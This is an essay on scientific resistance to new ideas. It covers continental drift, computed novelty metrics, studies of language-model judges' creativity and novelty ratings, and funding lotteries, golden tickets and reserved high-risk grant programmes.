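Some resistance to new theories is useful. In *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Bernard Barber traced resistance to sources including accepted theories, preferred methods, religious beliefs, professional standing and rivalry between schools. He thought some resistance was probably inevitable, because the theories and methods that help scientists make some discoveries can also keep them from recognizing others. But he didn't conclude that scientists were less open-minded than other people.

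Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, quoted Planck in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) but thought that resistance helped science. An experiment that contradicts an established theory may reveal a flaw in the theory, a faulty instrument or a mistake in the calculations. Scientists who trust the theory will keep working on the discrepancy, and many discrepancies disappear. Those that remain are much better evidence that the theory is wrong. *The Anna Karenina principle* (2011) likewise argues that science has to be conservative, or it would constantly switch to new paradigms.

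Kuhn wrote of an "essential tension" between tradition and innovation. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi interpreted it as a trade-off between accepting false ideas and rejecting true ones. Suppose that 5 of every 100 challenges to a well-tested theory are right. If a field's standard of evidence lets through 80 per cent of the right challenges and 10 per cent of the wrong ones, the field will accept 4 right ideas and about 10 wrong ones. A stricter standard might let through 60 per cent of the right challenges and 1 per cent of the wrong ones, so the field would accept 3 right ideas and about 1 wrong one. The other 2 right ideas would have to wait for better evidence.

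The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a community can benefit when some of its members work on the less likely theory. As an example in the spirit of his argument, suppose ten laboratories are trying to solve the same problem and agree that a new theory has an 80 per cent chance of being right and the old one a 20 per cent chance. Each laboratory working with the right theory has a 50 per cent chance of solving the problem, independently of the others, and those working with the wrong theory always fail.

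| Laboratories using the new theory | Laboratories using the old theory | Chance that someone solves the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 80% |
| 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 8 | 2 | 95% |
| 6 | 4 | 97.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 97% |

The best division leaves four laboratories working on a theory that everyone considers probably wrong, because a tenth laboratory on the new theory would add almost nothing. If every scientist worked on the most probable theory, nobody would work on the older one. Kitcher suggested that ambition could help keep some scientists on it, since a scientist with fewer rivals has a better chance of getting the credit. Stubbornness could have the same effect.

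This justifies continuing to work on an old theory, but not preventing others from working on a new one. If the new theory is the one with the 20 per cent chance, the same calculation gives it four laboratories long before most scientists believe it. *Thou shalt not take sides* (2015) makes a similar distinction. Individuals may find it hard to accept ideas that contradict their favourite theories, but a field as a whole has to leave room for such ideas to develop until scientists can test them.

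### Forty years of continental drift

Geologists were slow to accept continental drift, the forerunner of plate tectonics. The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then moved apart. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*, hostility to his idea kept him from getting a professorship in Germany, and he took one in Austria in 1924. At a symposium on the theory in New York in 1926, many speakers were sarcastic to the point of insult. Geologists debated drift widely in the 1920s, but few supported it by the 1940s, and it took until the late 1960s for most of them to accept that continents move.

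Some of Wegener's critics had good reasons. He had no convincing explanation of what moved the continents, and Trefil notes that parts of the theory were wrong, such as the idea that the continents' average height would increase over time. Other reasons had less to do with the evidence. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* cites historians who think Wegener's lack of training as a geologist counted against him. The historian Naomi Oreskes, whose account appears in Lateral's *faultlines in geology*, emphasises that American scientists believed good research should stay close to the objects of study. They distrusted sweeping theories that relied on inference, whoever proposed them.

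Resistance cannot account for the whole forty-year delay in accepting continental drift. Important early evidence came from the weak magnetism of ancient rocks, which preserves the direction of the Earth's magnetic field at the time they formed. Scientists did not have a magnetometer sensitive enough to measure it until the 1950s, so geologists in the 1930s could reasonably have thought Wegener was probably wrong.

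Geologists could have looked for better evidence without believing Wegener, but very few did. That neglect was probably the main harm caused by the resistance, though nobody can say how many years of delay it added. The ridicule must have made it worse, because a young geologist who saw how the profession treated Wegener had good reason to choose another subject.

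## Can computed measures of novelty replace human judges?

Most judges of new work are influenced by their tastes, and some, like Wegener's critics, also have methods and reputations to defend. Researchers can avoid these influences by using a novelty metric, a computed score of how unusual a work is compared with earlier work. Software can apply the same formula to millions of works. But the score has to match what people mean by novelty, and someone still has to find out which of the novel works are good.

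### Counting unusual references

The study of 49 journals measured novelty by which journals a manuscript cited together. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, applied a metric of this kind to 17.9 million papers. For every pair of journals, they counted how often papers published in the same year cited both. They then had a computer shuffle the citations at random, while keeping the number that each paper gave and received, and counted again. Comparing the real count with the shuffled ones gives each pair a score:

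$$z = \frac{\text{real count} - \text{average shuffled count}}{\text{standard deviation of the shuffled counts}}$$

If papers cite two journals together 40 times, and the counts from shuffled citations average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, the pair has a *z* of −4 and is atypical. In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a *z* of 21.55 when paired with *Experientia* and −17.67 when paired with *Life Sciences*.

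A paper with 30 references can contain 435 pairs, so Uzzi and colleagues summarised each paper with two numbers. The median *z* shows how conventional most of the paper's pairs are, and the 10th percentile shows whether it also has some atypical ones. The table gives the percentage of papers that became hits, meaning they were among the 5 per cent most cited after eight years.

| | More conventional median | Less conventional median |
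|---|---|---|
| Some atypical pairs (10th percentile below zero) | 9.11% | 5.33% |
| Few or no atypical pairs | 5.82% | 2.05% |

Papers with atypical pairs of references but a less conventional median pair became hits about as often as the average paper. The metric therefore predicts a paper's success poorly unless one also knows how conventional its other references are.

The measure also rates the journals a paper cites rather than its ideas. Uzzi and colleagues mention that Newton presented his laws of gravitation in accepted geometry instead of his new calculus. A metric based only on that familiar presentation would rate such a book as conventional. A routine paper can also look novel because its introduction cites something from a distant field.

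### Waiting for later citations

The disruption index uses the citations that a paper receives. It is high when a paper comes to eclipse the earlier work it builds on, as Lin, Evans and Wu (2022) describe it. In its usual form, the index is

$$D = \frac{a-b}{a+b+c}$$

where *a* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only its references. If these numbers are 60, 20 and 20, the index is 0.4. The maximum is 1, when everyone cites the new paper and nobody cites its sources.

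Missing data can produce that maximum by accident. If a database lacks a paper's reference list, *b* and *c* are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score. If old records have more such gaps than recent ones, science will seem to become less disruptive as the records improve. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) attributes a reported decline in disruptiveness to faults in the dataset.

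Even with perfect records, a grant panel could not use the index to assess a proposal, because nobody has cited the work yet. Like other citation measures, the index can be low simply because readers were reluctant to accept unfamiliar work.

### Measuring distance between ideas

Semantic distance can be calculated as soon as a text exists. Software represents a word or phrase as a list of numbers, based on the contexts in which it appears in a large collection of text. These numbers define a direction in space, and the distance between two phrases is

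$$\text{distance} = 1 - \cos\theta$$

where *θ* is the angle between their directions. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, give the example of someone who suggests using a shovel to fling tennis balls for a dog to chase. The angle between "shovel" and the suggestion is 68 degrees, so the distance is 1 − 0.37 = 0.63. "Coffee" and "drink" are 0.46 apart, and "coffee" and "write" 0.93.

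Semantic distance agrees only weakly with people's ratings of originality. Domanti and colleagues cite a correlation of .20, so distance accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in the ratings. This is unsurprising because an irrelevant answer, such as "parliamentary procedure" as a use for a shovel, might also score high on distance.

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) describes novelty search, a method based on another kind of distance. It belongs to evolutionary computation, in which a program creates many candidate solutions, selects some and varies them to produce the next generation. These programs usually select the candidates that come closest to a goal. But reaching a goal can require moving away from it first, so a robot rewarded for getting close to a maze's exit may get stuck in a dead end beside it.

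Novelty search ignores the goal and selects candidates that behave differently from others. The novelty of a candidate *x* is its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{distance}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here *μ*₁ is the nearest neighbour, *μ*₂ the second nearest, and so on. The neighbours come from the current population and an archive of earlier candidates, as *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* explains.

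Suppose we describe each robot's behaviour by the point where it stops, in metres east and north of the entrance. Three earlier robots stopped at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and *k* is 2. A new robot that stops at (4, 4) is 5 metres from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 5. The table compares it with two other new robots and shows how the scores change if we leave out the north coordinate or add two earlier robots, at (4, 3) and (3, 4), to the archive.

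| New robot stops at | Novelty | Novelty using the east coordinate only | Novelty with the larger archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| (4, 4) | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| (0, 6) | 5.5 | 0 | 4.3 |

The robot at (0, 6) is the most novel in the first column and the least novel in the second, although it did the same thing in both. The measured novelty of research depends just as much on the choice of features and reference set. For example, Boudreau and colleagues' count of new keyword pairs can detect a new combination of existing keywords, but not a completely new concept, which has no keyword yet.

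In Lehman and Stanley's experiments, novelty search found robots that solved a deceptive maze after significantly fewer attempts than a search that rewarded progress towards the exit. It also produced two-legged walkers that went significantly further. It did both without rewarding either achievement. But the researchers could tell when a robot had reached the exit or how far a walker had gone. If novelty search were applied to poems or theories, it would produce a varied collection, and someone would still have to pick out the good ones.

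### Random noise is novel too

All these metrics can give high scores to nonsense. If someone drew a paper's references at random from the whole of science, most of its journal pairs would probably have a *z* near or below zero. Fewer than 4 per cent of real papers have a median *z* that low, so the random list would look more novel than nearly all of them. Hughes and colleagues ruled out static by requiring that an observer can learn from a system's output, but a simple distance score has no such requirement.

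Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) ran into the problem in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* when they tried to produce stories that were less predictable but equally good. They measured predictability with a language model, which assigns a probability to each next token (a word or part of a word). A token's surprise is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats. A token with a probability of 1 in 2 has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 1 in 100 has a surprise of 4.6 nats. A story's score is the average surprise of its tokens.

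This score also depends on what text the model is given before the story. When Nik Khah and Bahreini first scored stories on their own, the one-word story "Silence" got 6.2 nats per token, because the model had no information about what kind of text would follow. They then put the writing prompt in front of every story before scoring it.

They tried to get less predictable stories from Zephyr, a small language model, in three ways. They first asked it to write something it would assign a probability below 10 per cent. The stories were no less predictable than usual, perhaps because the model wrote melodrama.

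Next, they raised the temperature, a setting that makes the model choose improbable words more often. This increased surprise by an average of 0.77 nats per token but damaged the stories. The two researchers read four pairs without knowing which story was which, and each time they judged the ordinary one both better and more creative. In one of the high-temperature stories, a character's map shows a river that, according to the next line, has not existed for centuries.

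Finally, they paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. The difference was smaller, and two of the four less predictable stories they read had serious breaks in logic, although another was the best of the eight. Eight pairs and two readers are too few to establish how often surprise and quality conflict. But the study shows why an experiment on bias against novelty needs a separate check of quality, since a judge who rejects incoherent stories may otherwise appear to be rejecting original ones.

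### Do model judges prefer the typical?

A language model that rates or compares works in place of a person could in principle assess novelty and quality together. But models learn from human text and human preferences, so they might also learn to prefer familiar work.

Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this on two small model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They compared the models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which for both families included learning from preferences. The seven versions wrote 1,389 very short stories. OLMo-2's stories were 7 to 9 per cent less surprising after training, and Zephyr's were about 24 to 25 per cent less surprising, as measured by a model from the other family that had not had this training.

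Each version then judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. The training had made the models write more predictably, but it hardly changed their preferences as judges. Nik Khah and Bahreini estimated that, when asked which story was better, no trained judge became even one percentage point more likely to choose the more predictable one. Because they used only ten writing prompts, they could not rule out an increase of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most.

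The training affected the judges' understanding of the word "creative". As a basic test, the researchers paired each of 60 stories with a copy whose words were in random order. The table shows how often each judge preferred the intact story.

| Judge | Asked which is "more creative" | Asked which is "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 before training | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2 after training (three versions) | 47–48% | 97–98% |
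| Zephyr before training | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr after the first stage | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr after the second stage | 40% | 98% |

Zephyr's first-stage judge rated the scrambled text more creative 87 per cent of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini think it treated "creative" as "unusual", without requiring any value. The other trained judges mostly picked whichever text came first. So a developer who asked one of these models which of two stories was more creative could get a confident but worthless answer. Larger models may not make this mistake, but the test is easy enough to run on any judge.

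The finding about predictability is also limited because each pair contained stories from different stages of training, so the researchers could not separate a preference for predictable writing from a preference for the writing of later models. A model may also have a preference that does not grow during training. Before training, OLMo-2 already slightly favoured the more predictable story, by about 2.5 percentage points on an average pair, while Zephyr showed no clear preference.

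Image metrics are more clearly biased toward typical examples. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) tested software that scores how well an image matches a description. One description calls for a pond, an animal beside it and a single small branch behind them. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch, while the incorrect image shows a cat, a more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong. They built 45,400 such pairs and had people judge 900 of them.

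A majority of human judges chose the correct image in 91 per cent of the animal pairs, 86 per cent of the pairs showing people and 82 per cent of the object pairs. CLIPScore, a widely used metric, was right only 25 to 32 per cent of the time. If it had merely missed the details that distinguished the images, it should have been right about half the time, so it seems to be biased towards typical images.

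The language model GPT-5 was right in 51 to 56 per cent of cases. This result is harder to interpret because Roy and colleagues counted equal scores as failures, so GPT-5 may have scored the typical images higher or given both images in many pairs the same score. The researchers also trained their own metric on similar pairs, and it was right in 91 to 98 per cent of cases. This suggests that developers can reduce the problem once they know which typical features to look for.

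### When the wording decides the verdict

Many systems that generate research ideas use model judges to score how novel those ideas are. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested six such judges on submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They selected 154 ideas whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. All came from accepted papers with ratings in the top tenth of their area. They paired these with rejected, low-rated ideas that reviewers had called unoriginal, or with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had generated in a single attempt.

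The researchers assumed that the generated ideas were less novel than the praised ones. To check this, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing which ideas came from a model. The professor agreed with the assumption for every pair, even though the best judge had misjudged 25 of them.

The judges' verdicts depended heavily on how the researchers phrased the question. When told that conference reviewers had judged one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which, GPT-5.4 got 94.8 per cent of the pairs with generated ideas right, counting ties as half right. When asked only which idea was novel, with no mention of reviewers, it got 45.8 per cent, slightly worse than chance. Its verdict changed on 55.8 per cent of the pairs, and on each of these at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong, whether or not the researchers' assumption holds. For Claude Opus 4.6,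 the same change in wording reduced accuracy from 100 to 86 per cent.

The usual remedies did not help much. Giving the judges abstracts of related papers improved some by up to 16 points but made no clear difference to others. The abstracts could also mislead them. One judge correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, then dismissed it after seeing separate papers on each. More reasoning had little effect, and two specialised novelty checkers did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt while costing up to 32 times as much.

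The choice of prompt can change which system appears to produce more novel ideas. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from stronger and weaker models, changing the prompt reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average. The stronger model's share of wins moved by as much as 29 percentage points. A developer could therefore report an improvement that came entirely from the choice of prompt.

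Even the perfect score deserves some caution, because the novel group contains only ideas that reviewers found original and also rated highly. It excludes ideas they found original but disliked, the ones a familiarity bias would affect most. A judge that does well on this test can predict clear verdicts by human reviewers, but may be no better than they are at recognising valuable work they reject.

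### Rewarding detail instead of originality

Developers can also train a model on human ratings of originality. OCSAI, for example, learned from ratings of 27,217 alternative uses for everyday objects. Domanti and colleagues cite correlations of up to .813 between its scores and people's ratings, far above the .20 for semantic distance. But such a model will tend to learn the raters' biases too.

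It may also fail on answers unlike those it learned from. Domanti and colleagues collected 1,265 uses for a shoe or a fork from 81 Italian students, and 3,548 from ChatGPT-4o. Two trained human raters, OCSAI, another specialised model called CLAUS, and ChatGPT-4o itself scored them. OCSAI's scores had a correlation of .59 with the human ratings for the students' answers but only .28 for all the answers together. (Part of the problem is that the human raters gave nearly everything about the same score.)

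All three automatic scorers gave ChatGPT's answers higher originality scores than the students'. To find out whether detail was raising the scores, the researchers cut every answer down to its core idea. This would reduce a description of a shoe filled with sand, pebbles and a tiny rake to "Portable Zen Garden". The table shows average scores on a five-point scale, with the students split into a less original half and a more original half.

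| Scorer | ChatGPT, full answers | Students, full answers | ChatGPT, core ideas | Students, core ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 1.99 | 1.96 and 2.11 | not rated | not rated |
| OCSAI | 2.87 | 2.62 and 2.70 | 2.77 | 2.46 and 2.80 |
| CLAUS | 3.31 | 2.96 and 3.09 | 3.02 | 2.95 and 3.10 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 3.49 | 2.37 and 3.07 | 2.06 | 2.04 and 2.78 |

ChatGPT's average score for its own answers fell by 1.43 points once the details were gone, much more than its scores for the students' answers. Domanti and colleagues conclude that the scorers' preference for machine answers disappeared. That conclusion is too strong for OCSAI. The researchers split the students by each scorer's own ratings, then compared all of ChatGPT's answers with those of the higher-rated half. The midpoint between the two halves' OCSAI scores is 2.63, still below the 2.77 for ChatGPT's answers.

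We also don't know how much of the reward for detail was a mistake, because details can help make an idea original. The human raters did not score the shortened answers, and might have marked them down too.

### Using a metric to question human scores

A funder could use these tools to decide which human decisions to check, though none is reliable enough to choose the winners of a grant competition. It could calculate a novelty score for every proposal and arrange a second review for any that the panel rejected despite a very high score. With 300 proposals, checking the rejected ones in the highest-scoring tenth would mean at most 30 extra reviews. Some of those proposals would turn out to be incoherent or not very new, but the funder would lose only the time spent reading them.

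A funder could also check whether its panels' scores fall as novelty rises, as Boudreau and colleagues did. A metric that agrees closely with human raters may not be the best one for this check. A model trained on the ratings of people who overlook or dislike certain kinds of originality may give the same works low novelty scores, and then the check won't detect the bias. Keyword pairs and semantic distance are cruder measures, but they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the particular works. The check can show that scores fall as novelty rises, but not how much of the fall is due to bias.

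When a panel uses a novelty metric in its decisions, it should keep the score separate from its judgement of quality. It should also be careful about rewarding the score directly, because applicants could raise it by adding a few references from distant fields. The score would then no longer show which proposals were unusual.

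## Do funding lotteries and reserved high-risk programmes correct the bias?

Funders can change which work they support by changing how they turn reviewers' opinions into grants, even if those opinions stay the same. In a partial lottery, reviewers screen out weak proposals and the funder draws winners at random from the rest, so small, unreliable differences in score don't decide who gets the money. A golden ticket lets one reviewer secure a grant for a proposal that the others would turn down. A reserved programme sets money aside for risky work, so bold proposals don't have to compete with safe ones.

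### How funders draw lots

The Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first major government funder to use a lottery, according to *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020). Since 2013, it has drawn lots for its Explorer Grants, which give NZ$150,000 to ideas that could transform health research. Applicants submit six pages without their names. Three panel members vote on whether the idea is potentially transformative and whether it is viable. If at least two vote yes, the application gets a random number in a spreadsheet, and the council funds applications in order of these numbers until the money runs out.

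HRC's *2024 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* add a third test, whether the research is likely to advance Māori health. They also let committee members "rescue" some proposals that the panel would otherwise not discuss. A rescued proposal still needs a majority to enter the draw.

In Germany, the Volkswagen Foundation began drawing lots in 2017 for "Experiment!", its programme for daring ideas. A jury first chose the best 15 to 20 proposals. The foundation then drew the same number at random from all the eligible proposals, including those the jury had chosen. Because the draw covered every eligible proposal, researchers could compare the drawn proposals with the jury's choices to test whether the jury had picked better projects than chance would.

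The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a design that *Rethink funding by putting the lottery first*, by Luebber, Krach and colleagues, calls a tiebreaker lottery. Reviewers rank proposals as usual, and the funder draws lots only among those they can't separate at the funding line. If a funder has 20 grants, 17 clear winners and 8 proposals tied for the last three places, only those 8 enter the draw.

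Since 2022, the British Academy has used a lottery to award its Small Research Grants, which give up to £10,000 to researchers in the humanities and social sciences. The academy's Fellows check whether each application is good enough, and those that pass enter the draw. Swain (2022) explained in *The British Academy is trialling a new, fairer method* that the academy wanted to reduce the work for applicants and assessors.

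### Bias before the draw

These lotteries differ in how much they leave to chance. Between 2013 and 2019, New Zealand's panels rejected 308 of 394 applications, while 30 lost in the draw and 56 won. In 2016 and 2018, the council had enough money for every application that passed, so none was rejected by chance. At the British Academy, about 60 per cent of applications have passed the first stage. In the 2025–26 round, it made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications, so at the usual pass rate about a third of those in the draw would have won.

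A lottery gives every proposal in the pool the same chance, but it can't help a proposal that reviewers have already rejected. Suppose a funder with 30 grants to award receives 100 novel and 100 conventional proposals of equal value. Because of familiarity bias, the panel passes 40 of the conventional proposals but only 20 of the novel ones.

| How the funder chooses 30 winners | Novel winners | Conventional winners |
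|---|---|---|
| Panel ranks the 60 that passed, and its bias again halves a novel proposal's chance | 6 | 24 |
| Lottery among the 60 that passed | 10 | 20 |
| No bias at either stage | 15 | 15 |

The lottery stops the panel from applying its bias a second time. This brings in four more novel projects, but the other five are still missing. The Volkswagen Foundation calls its procedure "blind to bias". That is true of the draw, but only 119 of the 594 applications in the 2017 round reached the jury, and 85 entered the draw.

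Hiding applicants' names, as New Zealand does, removes bias about who is applying but not bias against novelty. DORA (2025), an initiative to reform research assessment, notes that reviewers who don't know who wrote a proposal may still be biased about its topic.

Luebber and colleagues propose moving the lottery ahead of review. The funder would draw applicants first, then have reviewers judge the winners' proposals against a standard rather than against one another. A novel proposal would no longer have to beat a conventional one, though reviewers could still decide that it fell short of the standard. Luebber and colleagues compared this design with three others in a simulation, so their results depend on what they assumed about reviewers.

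### Have lotteries funded bolder work?

Most evaluations have examined whether researchers accept a lottery or who wins, rather than whether the winning projects are more novel. Liu and colleagues surveyed New Zealand's applicants, 39 per cent of whom replied. Of the respondents, 63 per cent found a draw acceptable for Explorer Grants and 25 per cent did not, but they were almost evenly split over using it for other grants. Among applicants from 2013 to 2018, 78 per cent of winners approved of the draw for Explorer Grants, compared with 44 per cent of those the panel had rejected.

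The draw also did not save applicants much work. Three quarters said it made no difference to the time they spent, perhaps because they still had to convince a panel. The British Academy reports that its applications rose from about 600 a round to over 1,100. Its assessors therefore have more to read, even if each decision is quicker. The British Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) reports that early results suggested the winners had become more diverse in ethnicity and institution. That is fairer, but a more diverse group of researchers does not necessarily propose more novel work.

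Grant winners in Germany said that the lottery helped risky research, according to Times Higher Education's *German funder sees early success in grant-by-lottery trial* (2020). But winners have a reason to favour the lottery, and the article adds that it was too early to tell whether it would lead to more breakthroughs.

*Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It covers an Austrian programme that combines a lottery with anonymous proposals and money reserved for risky research. The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) runs the programme and commissioned the evaluation. It has made 107 awards from 1,135 applications since the programme began. Two members of the fund's board score each proposal, then an international jury picks some winners outright and places other proposals it considers "worthy of funding"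 in a pool. The fund draws about as many winners from the pool by lottery as the jury has picked.

Vingre and colleagues report that applicants' past citations mattered less under the lottery, while the novelty of their earlier publications mattered more. The first result is expected, because a draw doesn't depend on reputation. A fair draw can also remove a jury's preference for conventional applicants, but it can't give novel ones an advantage. If novel applicants did especially well, either the jury had already put more of them in the pool or they were lucky. Few proposals reached the draw, and the evaluators call these results indicative. Like the studies of European and Swiss grants, this analysis measured the novelty of the applicants' past work, not of their proposals.

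The evaluators also found that citations to funded researchers' later work varied more in 1000 Ideas than in the fund's standard programme. They attribute this to the funding, because the difference among unfunded applicants was not statistically significant. The figures make that doubtful:

| Standard deviation of citation impact after the decision | Standard programme | 1000 Ideas |
|---|---|---|
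| Funded | 2.45 | 3.01 |
| Unfunded | 2.52 | 2.97 |

The gap between the programmes is 0.56 for funded applicants and 0.45 for unfunded ones, so most of the extra variation may come from the kind of researcher who applies to 1000 Ideas.

More encouragingly, a comparison of funded and unfunded applicants over time found that the winners' research became more novel after the award than that of applicants who missed out. Novelty here means combining fields in unusual ways. The programme therefore probably leads to some novel work that would not have happened otherwise. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the lottery from that of the money, the anonymous review or the fund's explicit tolerance of failure. In *Funding high-risk research*, Vingre recommends keeping the programme separate because its tolerance of failure would be hard to preserve in an ordinary one.

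### Proposals that divide reviewers

A lottery treats every proposal in the pool alike, whether reviewers disagreed strongly about it or were indifferent to it. A funder that averages reviewers' scores also ignores how much they disagreed. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked whether scientists would ignore disagreement too if they made the funding decisions.

They recruited 313 biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants and asked each to rank four proposals for funding in each of four rounds. The titles and abstracts came from real grants, but the experimenters randomly assigned each proposal a set of 30 reviewers' scores. (NIH scores run from 1, the best, to 9, the worst. The scores here are reversed, so 9 is the best.) Participants saw all the scores, their average and their spread. Because the scores were randomly assigned, differences in the proposals'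 quality could not explain a preference for a wide spread.

A proposal's average score had the largest effect on whether scientists chose it. Raising the average by one standard deviation made them 18 percentage points more likely to choose the proposal, from a baseline of 33 per cent. They also preferred proposals whose scores disagreed more, and raising the variance by one standard deviation added 1.8 points. Two proposals had the same average, 6.3, but variances of 3.3 and 9.5. Ranking by average, as the NIH does, would put both near the middle of the set. Ranking by the scientists' preferences would move the more divisive one up to the 63rd percentile and the other down to the 44th.

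Scientists whose own research was closer to the proposal had a stronger preference for proposals that reviewers disagreed about, while disagreement made little difference to those furthest from it. In the medical school experiment, near experts gave the lowest scores, so an expert may judge a proposal's flaws harshly and still see a split panel as a reason to fund it. Proposals that split reviewers into two opposing camps got no extra support beyond the effect of the variance in their scores.

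Carson and colleagues estimate that using the scientists' preferences would change about 5 per cent of funding decisions, or 10 per cent if funders used the preferences of those closer to the topic. It is unclear whether this modest change would be an improvement, because the experiment measured what scientists want to fund and did not test whether divisive proposals turn out better. Only about 9 per cent of the scientists contacted took part, and they were not spending real money. Disagreement is also an uncertain sign of novelty, because reviewers at the medical school did not disagree more about novel proposals than about others.

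### One reviewer's golden ticket

A golden ticket lets one reviewer guarantee funding for a proposal whatever the other reviewers think. Some foundations have used them, and reformers have proposed giving NIH programme officers a similar power. The ticket is meant to keep a single hostile review from blocking a bold proposal. Carson and colleagues cite a study by Jerrim and de Vries in which one negative review cut a proposal's chance of funding from about 55 to 25 per cent, even when the other reviews were good.

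The table shows how different rules would treat three proposals if a funder had one grant and five reviewers.

| Rule | Scores 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | Scores 9, 9, 6, 3, 3 | Scores 7, 7, 6, 6, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (variance) | 6.0 (0) | 6.0 (7.2) | 6.4 (0.24) |
| Fund the highest average | loses | loses | wins |
| Draw from all with an average of at least 6 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
| Draw from all with no score below 5 | 1 in 2 | no chance | 1 in 2 |
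| The first reviewer uses a golden ticket on her favourite | loses | wins | loses |

The first two proposals have the same average score, but only the second has a strong supporter. The golden ticket would fund it, while a lottery that excludes any proposal with a low score would reject it before the draw. The screening rule can therefore matter more than whether funding is decided by lottery.

Golden tickets work best when reviewers' tastes differ. Suppose each of five reviewers independently has a 10 per cent chance of loving an unusual proposal. The chance that at least one does is 41 per cent, but the chance that a majority do is under 1 per cent. But if all five share the same bias towards familiar work, nobody will use a ticket on the proposal. A ticket can also fund a bad proposal that has one enthusiastic supporter, so a funder should limit how many each reviewer gets.

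Carson and colleagues tested whether bad reviews count for too much. In their experiment, replacing a middling score with the worst one hurt a proposal about as much as replacing it with the best one helped. Scientists who see all the scores may therefore not need a special rule to keep them from overreacting to one bad review. The experiment did not test golden tickets.

### Money set aside for risk

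In a second experiment, Carson and colleagues asked 250 other scientists to choose four proposals out of ten and then told them to drop one. The scientists tended to drop a proposal whose scores varied more than those of the proposals they kept. When they could add a fifth proposal instead, they did not favour proposals with more varied scores. A temporary budget cut could therefore remove bold projects that a later increase would not bring back, which is an argument for giving such projects their own budget.

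The NIH has several programmes reserved for high-risk research. Its Pioneer Awards, which began in 2004, support individual scientists for five years and do not require preliminary results. But reviewers in a reserved programme still have to choose between applicants, and they may pick the safest of the risky proposals. A reserved programme can also give reviewers in the main programme an excuse to send anything unusual elsewhere.

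Another approach is to fund people for longer and let them decide what to work on. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, appoints scientists for renewable terms of several years, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared the institute's investigators from when terms lasted five years with similarly accomplished scientists who depended on NIH grants and had won early-career prizes.

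After their appointment, the Hughes investigators published an estimated 39 per cent more papers than expected from the comparison group, and 96 per cent more hits, meaning papers in the top 1 per cent for citations. The share of their papers that became hits therefore rose by about 40 per cent. They also had more flops, meaning papers that did worse than their own least-cited earlier work, and changes in their topics suggested they were exploring new questions. One would expect both more hits and more flops from people taking bigger risks.

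This is the best evidence that a way of funding can change how novel scientists' work is, but the institute did not choose its investigators at random and may have picked people who were about to do something remarkable anyway. They also received more money and prestige, so the longer terms may not explain the whole effect. Longer grants help only the scientists a funder selects, and the European Research Council's panels were less likely to select applicants with a history of novel work.

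### Objections to these schemes

Critics of lotteries object that a draw ignores what reviewers know. Reviewers' scores do have some predictive value, since Li and Agha found that NIH grants with a score one standard deviation worse received 15 per cent fewer citations. The loss from a lottery depends on the range of scores in its pool. If the proposals are spread evenly over one standard deviation, funding a random half instead of the best-scoring half would reduce citations by roughly 4 per cent. In a tiebreaker lottery, the loss would be much smaller because the range is narrower. Several of New Zealand's applicants suggested another compromise, which was to fund the outstanding proposals directly and draw lots only for the others.

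A draw also makes decisions harder to explain, because the funder can't tell a losing applicant what was wrong with the proposal, and there may have been nothing wrong with it. New Zealand's council tells such applicants that their proposals were "fundable but not funded". Austria gives them about half a page of feedback and lets them resubmit the following year. It does not tell winners whether they were chosen by the jury or by the draw, which may protect them from stigma. About half of the unfunded Austrian applicants who answered the survey associated the draw with a greater risk of selecting poor projects.

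Reserved money creates a different problem, because applicants can relabel safe work as bold. In Austria, 86 per cent of winners strongly agreed that their projects were novel or unconventional, but so did 84 per cent of unfunded applicants, so a funder would learn almost nothing from such claims. New Zealand tells applicants not to submit ideas developed enough for its other grants, but a panel still has to judge whether they have complied. Small grants reduce the temptation to relabel, but they also limit what a bold project can do.

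### Trials that could settle the question

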